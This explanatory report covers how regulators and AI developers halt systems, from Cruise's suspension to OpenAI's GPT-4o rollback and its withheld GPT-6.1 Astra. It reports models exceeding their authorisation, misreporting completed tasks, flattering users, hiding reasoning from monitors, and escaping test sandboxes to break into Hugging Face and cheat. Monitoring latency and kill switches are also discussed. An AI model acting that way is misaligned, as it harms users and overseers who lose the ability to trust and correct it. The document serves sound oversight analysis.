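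Cruise might not have survived even if it had described the dragging on 3 October. The DMV has acted against only one other company, Pony.ai. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly took away the company's permit. Pony.ai corrected the faulty code immediately, and NHTSA accepted the repair, but the DMV did not reinstate the permit until late 2022, and then only with a safety driver in the car. Cruise might also have waited a year if it had disclosed the dragging, although it would have avoided the criminal case.

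### Evidence in the company's hands

The DMV had no recording of its own. Cruise owned the cameras and sensor logs and employed the engineers who could interpret them. A regulator investigating a hosted AI model is in much the same position, because the developer keeps the records of what the model did.

Misrepresentation is a sensible ground for suspension. It let the DMV act before finishing a technical investigation, and it means a company that hides a fault risks losing its permit even if the fault is minor. But the rule deters only a company that expects to be caught. The DMV found out because Cruise had dealt with several agencies that talked to each other. If Cruise had reported only to the DMV, the fact that its car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet might have stayed hidden much longer.

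The 2026 rules give the DMV more ways to obtain evidence. Companies with deployment permits must now send it their full federal crash reports. Previously, the DMV could require crash reports only from companies with testing permits, though others sent them voluntarily. The DMV can also demand video and other records after an incident, with a shorter deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard. A company that does not respond can lose its permit after 30 days' notice, and one that misrepresents safety information can still lose its permit immediately.

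The rules on collisions require a company to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before the impact. Surprisingly, they set no minimum for the time after it, even though the Cruise car dragged the woman after the impact. The DMV can ask for later footage, but can get it only if the company has kept it.

### Smaller steps

The DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026. Like the EU's ladder from dialogue to recall, they give the regulator options short of a complete halt. The DMV can now:

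- reduce the number of cars in an area;
- limit where a company operates, on which types of road and in what weather;
- shorten its hours;
- require a test driver or support worker in the car.

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also mentions speed limits. The rules themselves don't name speed, but their list is open-ended.

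A company normally gets 30 days' notice of a restriction. If it asks for a hearing within ten days, the DMV must hold the hearing before the restriction takes effect. If there is an imminent hazard, the DMV can act at once, and the company has the same hearing rights that Cruise had over its deployment permit. Restrictions, like suspensions, have no end date. The DMV lifts them when the company's data convince it that the problem is solved.

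These powers would have been most useful in August 2023, when Cruise agreed to halve its fleet. If it had refused, the DMV would have had to close the service or do nothing. A fleet limit also suits the problem of blocked streets well, because the problem shrinks with the number of cars.

A fleet limit would have been a poor response to the October crash. Every car with the same software could have made the same mistake, and halving the fleet would only have halved the chance of another dragging. A safety driver would have helped more, because a person in the car could have kept it still. But to choose a partial restriction, the DMV needed reliable information about what else might go wrong, and it had just lost confidence in the company that held this information, so I think the full suspension was justified. Partial restrictions would have been more useful later, to return Cruise to paid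 service under supervision once it had fixed the software and answered the DMV's questions.

The new rules also let the DMV immediately suspend vehicles that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system. This is narrower than suspending a whole fleet, but it gives companies a reason not to report defects, since a report exposes their cars to suspension.

Local emergency officials can now order the shortest halts. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars belonging to Waymo, another robotaxi company, stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. According to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*, provisions in force since 1 July 2026 require companies to keep a dedicated emergency line. Officials can also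 declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Unlike a suspension, the order has a set duration, which the official can extend.

Since the same date, police have been able to issue notices to companies whose cars break traffic laws. According to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, the notices carry no specified penalty, but the DMV has warned that repeated or severe violations may lead to restrictions or the loss of a permit. By the Assembly's hearing on 8 June 2026, the DMV had acted against only Pony.ai and Cruise, in both cases under the old rules.

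## OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI made the decision itself, before the public had the model, so no customer lost a working product. By contrast, people were already using the faulty GPT-4o update when OpenAI reversed it in 2025.

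### Persistence and permission

In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said that the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its task and authorisation, and that it communicated poorly with users about its work. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, described the communication problem as deception. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* adds that the model could give users a false impression of which tasks it had completed.

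Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. For example, a model asked to repair a program may lack the password to a database it needs. A lazy model gives up, while a persistent one looks for another way in and may try a colleague's password that it finds in an old file. Training that rewards a model for finishing the job can encourage such workarounds. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so in that respect OpenAI was withholding a better product.

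The two faults make each other worse. OpenAI had designed the model to handle complex tasks with less human help, so users would have seen less of the work and relied more on the model's report of it. If the model uses a colleague's password and omits that from its report, the user has no reason to check.

"Deception" may cover different failures. A model that hides a forbidden step from its user is more worrying than one that writes careless summaries, and the two would need different fixes. The published accounts don't show how much of each kind of failure OpenAI found.

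### What OpenAI disclosed

According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not identify. Jain's quoted remarks include no scores or pass mark, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had narrowly missed the standard or failed badly.

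They also could not tell whether OpenAI's standard was relative or fixed. If OpenAI requires each model to behave at least as well as the last one, the standard depends on how well the last one behaved. If it sets a fixed limit, such as one unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks, the comparison with the predecessor is irrelevant, and customers would want to know whether the predecessor meets the limit too.

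OpenAI announced the decision at a convenient time. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that Sam Altman was due to address the company's developer conference the next day, and that its president, Greg Brockman, was expected at a White House meeting on AI. After a summer of incidents involving its models, OpenAI had an interest in looking careful. But it also gave up a launch just before its own conference and admitted that its newest model was less honest than the previous one. If OpenAI had only wanted good publicity, it could have said nothing about the model in October.

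OpenAI's decision was nearly the reverse of selective withdrawal, since the company withheld the model and announced the bad result, though it still chose how much of that result to announce.

### A pause that ended with another model

Some journalists called the decision a delay and others called it a cancellation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company keeps back until it has had time to satisfy its own safety rules. This describes a pause, but the next version OpenAI released was GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second overall on 17 November, seven weeks after Jain's announcement.

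The halt was therefore closer to a withdrawal followed by a replacement. Users might reasonably want to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired GPT-6.1 or was trained separately, because a repair may hide a fault without removing its cause. In its November post, OpenAI describes general changes, including safety cases and a requirement for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and acknowledges that these requirements slow releases.

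OpenAI had halted other work on its models that summer and autumn, some of it for much clearer periods.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach in July | Paused some advanced training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Had slowed Astra's release because of the model's hacking abilities |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under new security requirements |
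| After an incident on 20 September | Stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days |
| 28 September | Announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Mid-November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

The first pause came after two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its account of the work leading up to Astra, OpenAI said it held back some larger training runs for more than two weeks while it set stricter requirements for them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests the August slowdown may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

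The 11-day stop came after a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which draws on the November post. OpenAI said at the time that it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, which is a vague condition but more than it gave for GPT-6.1 Astra.

The company has also built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not written its own off switch. Speed is very important when a model is already on the internet. The company can stop an unreleased product by not releasing it, and most of the delay comes from deciding to do so.

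### Three written promises

Most leading developers publish a framework describing which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. A loophole in a company's framework may therefore weaken the laws that rely on it.

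The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

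These levels measure what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Jain objected to how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved, so the levels alone do not explain the decision, and a reader of the framework could not have predicted it. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

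Fortune (2025) reported that, under the 2025 version, OpenAI would also consider releasing a model with a critical level of risk if another developer had already released a similar one. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions narrow the exception, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

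Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. In the 2025 versions, when a model reached one of these levels, a corporate governance body had to find the safety case adequate before general release. Google warned in the February 2025 version that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2026, Google added lower tiers that it tracks before a model reaches the most serious levels for weapons and misalignment (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). These tiers could give the company more time to prepare a halt.

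| Framework | Who decides | What can stop a release | If a competitor goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Leadership, on the advice of an internal group and with board oversight | A High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | OpenAI may relax its requirements |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), July version | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A very advanced model without a strong safety argument, in two market situations | Anthropic may not have to delay |
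| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A corporate governance body | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case | Google's measures may depend on what others do |

Each company judges its own compliance, as under the EU's code of practice, and none gives an outside tester a veto. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI studied the public documents of all three developers and found no named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model. They found one named role that could approve a model for temporary use before an audit was complete, but none that could then withdraw it.

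### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, committed the company to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next danger level. The May 2025 version was more flexible, but it still allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the danger thresholds or the company had put the required safeguards in place.

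On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0. The policy's current introduction attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each developer acting alone has too little reason to do what would be best for everyone. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

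A promise to delay survives in an appendix, for "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The promise applies in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
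- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until it at least matches their protections.

Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in March and expects a competitor with poor safeguards to finish one in April. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic lacks a clear lead, and the second does not apply because the competitor is unsafe. A third company with excellent safeguards would not change this, because the second promise requires evidence about all relevant competitors. The policy thus leaves Anthropic free to continue when a race is most dangerous. This follows from the policy's reasoning, but it also means one careless company can release Anthropic from its promise.

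Anthropic may still pause whenever it likes. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April, after readers asked about the wording of version 3.0, and wrote in the July text that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This freedom is useful to managers who already want to pause, but much less useful to an employee trying to persuade them, who can no longer point to a rule.

The new policy improves on the old one in other ways. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks and explain why the benefits justify them. If it justifies going ahead largely because competitors create the same risks anyway, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. Otherwise, the board and the trust learn of the decision afterwards. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and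 the board receives an update every quarter.

Anthropic can also change the policy. The board approves amendments after consulting the trust, and it approved four between February and July. The July revision clarified when AI has accelerated research enough to count as "dramatic". If AI tools sped up the work enormously but something else slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant, Anthropic would not consider that part of the threshold crossed. Reasonable arguments support this reading, but it makes the promises to delay somewhat less likely to apply.

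OpenAI's experience in the autumn is some evidence against the fear behind the February change. It withheld a model with no agreement that competitors would wait, and seven weeks later it had one of the two highest-ranked models in the world. A company of its size can evidently withstand a short pause. But Anthropic's argument concerns a pause that might last until somebody solves a hard safety problem, and seven weeks is too short to test that argument.

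### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a way for developers who fear pausing alone to pause together. Under the proposal, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development work, and other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. Researchers then analyse the danger and prepare safeguards, and the companies resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

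An example with invented numbers shows why coordination might be necessary. Two developers each have a dangerous model. Each pause removes half of the danger, and that reduction is worth $100 million to each company. If both pause, each also loses $100 million in delayed sales, so each ends up $100 million better off. If only one pauses, it loses $400 million because customers switch to its competitor, which gains $300 million from them. Overall, the company that paused is $300 million worse off and its competitor is $400 million better off.

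Each company therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does, and both end up with nothing when they could have had $100 million each. A penalty of more than $300 million for continuing would make pausing the better choice. Alaga and Schuett's four versions differ in where the pressure to pause comes from.

In the voluntary version, the pressure to pause comes from the public. A company that continues after a competitor finds a danger may lose customers, staff or political goodwill, although public anger would have to do great damage to outweigh the gains in the example. In the second version, developers agree with one another to pause under stated conditions. The third adds a single auditor who tests the models of several developers, all of whom have agreed to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, a law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous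 capabilities.

Competition law is the main legal obstacle. Competitors generally may not agree to hold back their products, because customers then pay more or wait longer. An agreement to pause AI development could look much the same to a competition authority, and companies might even want to delay an expensive new model for commercial reasons. Alaga and Schuett still consider the scheme promising, but say its supporters must find a way to avoid breaking antitrust law.

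The size of this problem depends heavily on which version is chosen. Voluntary pausing is the safest private arrangement, provided each company decides alone, and a direct agreement is the riskiest. A common auditor can keep commercially sensitive information from passing between competitors and check that a danger is real, but the companies have still agreed on a joint halt. A legal requirement largely avoids the problem because the companies are obeying the state rather than making an agreement with each other. But a legislature has to pass it, and governments have their own reasons for imposing or refusing a pause.

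An auditor would also help with Anthropic's conditional promises. The second promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about its competitors' models and safeguards, and a company rarely has such evidence about another company's unreleased model. An auditor who had tested all the companies' models could supply it.

By September 2026, the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly calling for slower development. OpenAI's decision matched the first part of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, since the company tested a model, found a fault and stopped the release. The next part requires other developers to learn enough to check their own work. Competitors could learn from Jain's public statement that persistence may come at the expense of obedience and honesty, which is useful, but not which tests had revealed the problem.

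### Use inside the company

Cancelling a model's release does not necessarily stop the developer's staff from using it. According to OpenAI's November post, a model goes through research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reach external deployment. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well, but it is unclear from the published remarks whether employees could continue to use the model.

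In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a "blocking" alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before staff could start using it. A model could pass that evaluation and still fail a stricter one for public release. Jain described the standard for models that reach users as particularly high.

A lower standard for staff makes sense for some dangers. Employees are less likely than anonymous customers to ask for help with a bioweapon, and there are fewer of them to watch. The case for a lower standard is weak when the danger is a model exceeding its permissions. Such a model could do more damage inside OpenAI, because employees may connect it to the company's code, its internal messages and the systems that run its research. Most customers give a model access to much less.

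Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes an incident from before the Astra decision. An unreleased OpenAI model had instructions to keep its test results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Researchers often use versions without the safeguards added for the public, which makes theft or misuse by an insider more serious. Because developers also use their models to write research code, a model could subtly spoil the experiments meant to make its successor safe. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared internal use to a test flight in which the aeroplane falls on people who were not on board.

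On 24 November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies could safely release their strongest models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* says that some of these models had concealed their reasoning in tests or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

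Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Business Today's *'Stop training new models': OpenAI and Anthropic employees raise alarm* reports that Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's answer addresses the harder problem, because a company that stops only its releases can keep training and using ever stronger models that outsiders never test.

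Withholding a release prevents misuse by hundreds of millions of potential users, and a developer can monitor a few thousand employees far more closely. Monitoring inside the companies still had obvious limits in June. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI reviewed about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but that each review came about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read about thirty summaries a week. A control that can stop a model in 35 seconds is of limited use if the warning takes half an hour. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every internal use in which a model has access to tools.

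Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. That determination may come well after employees start using the model, and they can continue using it in the meantime. California law also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and report on them every quarter. Outsiders can learn through both rules that a dangerous model exists, but neither rule gives them a way to stop its use.

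## The rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, reached everyone who used the product. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. Within four days of completing the release, OpenAI had replaced the update with an earlier version.

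ChatGPT told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). More seriously, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes, and many of them wanted advice on deeply personal matters.

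### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completed the release |
| 26–27 April | Users complained, and OpenAI studied their feedback |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the earlier version |
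| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI finished the rollback, first for free users and then for paying ones |

About two days after completing the release, OpenAI took its first emergency measure by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. After users raised the alarm, OpenAI alone decided what to do.

Users had little warning that the model had changed. Sam Altman posted that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". A user who suddenly received lavish praise from ChatGPT could easily have missed both announcements.

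### How training came to reward flattery

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often indicates a real mistake, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

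An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer earns 8 points from the main signal and 5 from the thumbs data, while a flattering answer earns 5 and 9. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight and the thumbs data the rest, the frank answer scores 7.4 and the flattering one 5.8. If the main signal's share falls to 50%, the flattering answer scores 7 and the frank one 6.5, so training makes flattery more common.

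The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that staff traced the fault to the weight given to conversations that users liked. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is the most likely cause, but this is unproven because OpenAI published no measurements of what each change contributed.

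### What the tests measured

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The offline tests used fixed sets of prompts to measure maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.

OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly checked whether the model would help a malicious user. They also covered its answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI was developing tests for invented facts and deception, though it used them mainly to track progress. A model could pass the safety tests and still flatter a user who shared a bad poem and hoped for praise, because that user is not malicious.

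OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new versions. The company compared their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used ChatGPT. A version that staff called HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return the next day, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

This trial was almost bound to miss the fault, because OpenAI measured success by users' approval, and flattery wins approval. Including more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, but running the trial for longer might have helped, since the company later admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

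The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new version of the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that the update felt slightly off.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be literally true if the team never entered the complaint in a formal test report. Even so, the employees' account suggests that OpenAI knew more about the problem before release than it implied.

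OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' misgivings justified holding back an update that had scored well. It released the update because the trial users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The choice should have been easier than the company made it sound, because ChatGPT already had a working model and another week or two of testing would have done little harm.

OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior, already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

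### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI promised on 2 May to treat faults in a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and problems with its personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the live trial looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, to let volunteers try some models before release, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

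OpenAI was using a sycophancy test by August. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model 0.052, where lower is better. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so its tests may overstate the improvement if they measure sycophancy in the same way as that score.

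Outside research supports the direction of the change. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes a study from the City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

It is less clear whether testers' doubts alone can now stop a release. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra does not settle this, because that model had also done badly in measured tests. The harder case is one like April 2025, when the scores were good and only the testers objected.

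OpenAI got faster at noticing one kind of fault after release. In June 2025, it rolled back an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. Automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags, so the company did not have to wait for a public outcry. Its pre-release tests had again missed the problem.

OpenAI kept its promise about announcements unevenly. The note on a June 2025 upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode lists known limitations, including unintended sounds resembling advertisements. The notes on updates to ChatGPT's everyday "Instant" models in February, March and May 2026 describe improvements but list no known limitations. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning and also reduced a setting it had meant to leave alone. The release notes first mention this on 4 February, more than three weeks later.

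The commercial pressure behind the April decision remained. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

### How a rollback works

To roll back a model, a developer needs the earlier version's weights and settings, and enough computers to run it for all users. It then redirects users' requests from the new version to the old one. Moving everyone at once could overload the servers or expose a forgotten incompatibility, so engineers usually move traffic in steps and watch for errors. OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours, which the company attributed to keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems.

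The change to the system prompt gave OpenAI time to roll back the model. Rewriting a prompt is much faster than replacing a model, but OpenAI acknowledges that prompts have a more limited effect than further training. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, made a similar point during the rollback. Once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights, and an instruction to stop flattering people can only partly suppress it.

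A rollback also brings back the earlier version's faults. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and publicly described its behaviour as more balanced. But Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding.

The rollback removed the worst version but not the underlying problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases show why OpenAI should have tested GG, the version it was restoring, as carefully as the one it was removing, though they do not show that GG caused the crises or that an older model would have prevented them.

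A rollback can be riskier when other companies' products depend on the model. Developers use OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. They can choose a dated snapshot, which stays the same, or a name such as "chatgpt-4o-latest", which points to whichever version ChatGPT is using. A product that uses "chatgpt-4o-latest" can change twice in a week without any action by its developer.

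Suppose a tutoring company notices the flattery on Saturday and adds a firm instruction to criticise pupils' work. After the rollback, the same instruction might make the older model needlessly harsh. Few companies could have adjusted their products much to a version that lasted only days, but many would have done so after six months, and a sudden return to the old model could then break those products.

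Dated snapshots avoid this problem, but only if the developer provides them, and a company using one still has to switch if the snapshot proves faulty. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated GPT-4o model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that OpenAI shut the "latest" address in February 2026 without having done so. The newest dated version was from November 2024, so companies that had tuned their products to later versions could not get the same model back.

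### What users lost when GPT-4o disappeared

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, by Wu's count, and many people wanted it back.

This removal was a product decision, not a safety halt. Willison (2025) notes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI retired several other models at the same time. OpenAI also presented GPT-5 as a way to simplify ChatGPT into a single system. Although reports of delusions among users had already appeared, OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days, which it would hardly have done if it had withdrawn the model as dangerous.

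*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the #Keep4o protest. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, often as a friend or companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One user who had treated the model as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Such users had spent months learning how the model responded, and much of that effort was useless with GPT-5.

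Many protesters also objected to having no choice. Lai argues that this lack of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights, although the data can show only that the two occurred together. The posts came from just 381 accounts, and people who join a protest are unlikely to be typical of ChatGPT's users, so the percentages describe only the protesters.

Altman conceded that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. OpenAI restored the model for paying users but not free ones, starting with Plus subscribers. VentureBeat reported that by 12 August it was available by default to all paying users, and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

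A developer that withdraws a model for safety reasons would cause the same losses, usually without time to warn anyone. A fallback model helps, but Wu concludes from 61,846 posts that a newer model does not necessarily replace the old one for the people who used it. They may have lost a familiar way of working or a companion's manner, which better test scores do not restore.

Withdrawing a model hurts users who are attached to it, but their attachment can also be part of the danger. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* describes a man who said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. It also reports that a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. A model that encourages dependence will provoke more protest when the developer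 withdraws it, so a large protest is weak evidence that the developer should have kept it.

OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It cited declining use, but The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had also struggled to contain the model's potential for harm, so safety probably played a larger part than it had in August. Only 0.1% of users, roughly 800,000 people, still chose GPT-4o, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*. OpenAI gave them 15 days' notice. When it retired two less popular models from ChatGPT later that year, it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3.

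## Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026, some AI models broke into the computers of real companies while taking tests of hacking ability. The tests themselves did damage, unlike OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, which failed by missing a fault. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed such incidents between July and September. Tests of this kind typically ask a model to attack a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure everything the models could do, so the main protection for everyone else was the isolation of the test environment.

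### How the models got out

OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated, while working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, copies of its models began leaving one another notes in a shared software service in May and later used flaws in that service to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test and broke in to look for them. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat, according to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

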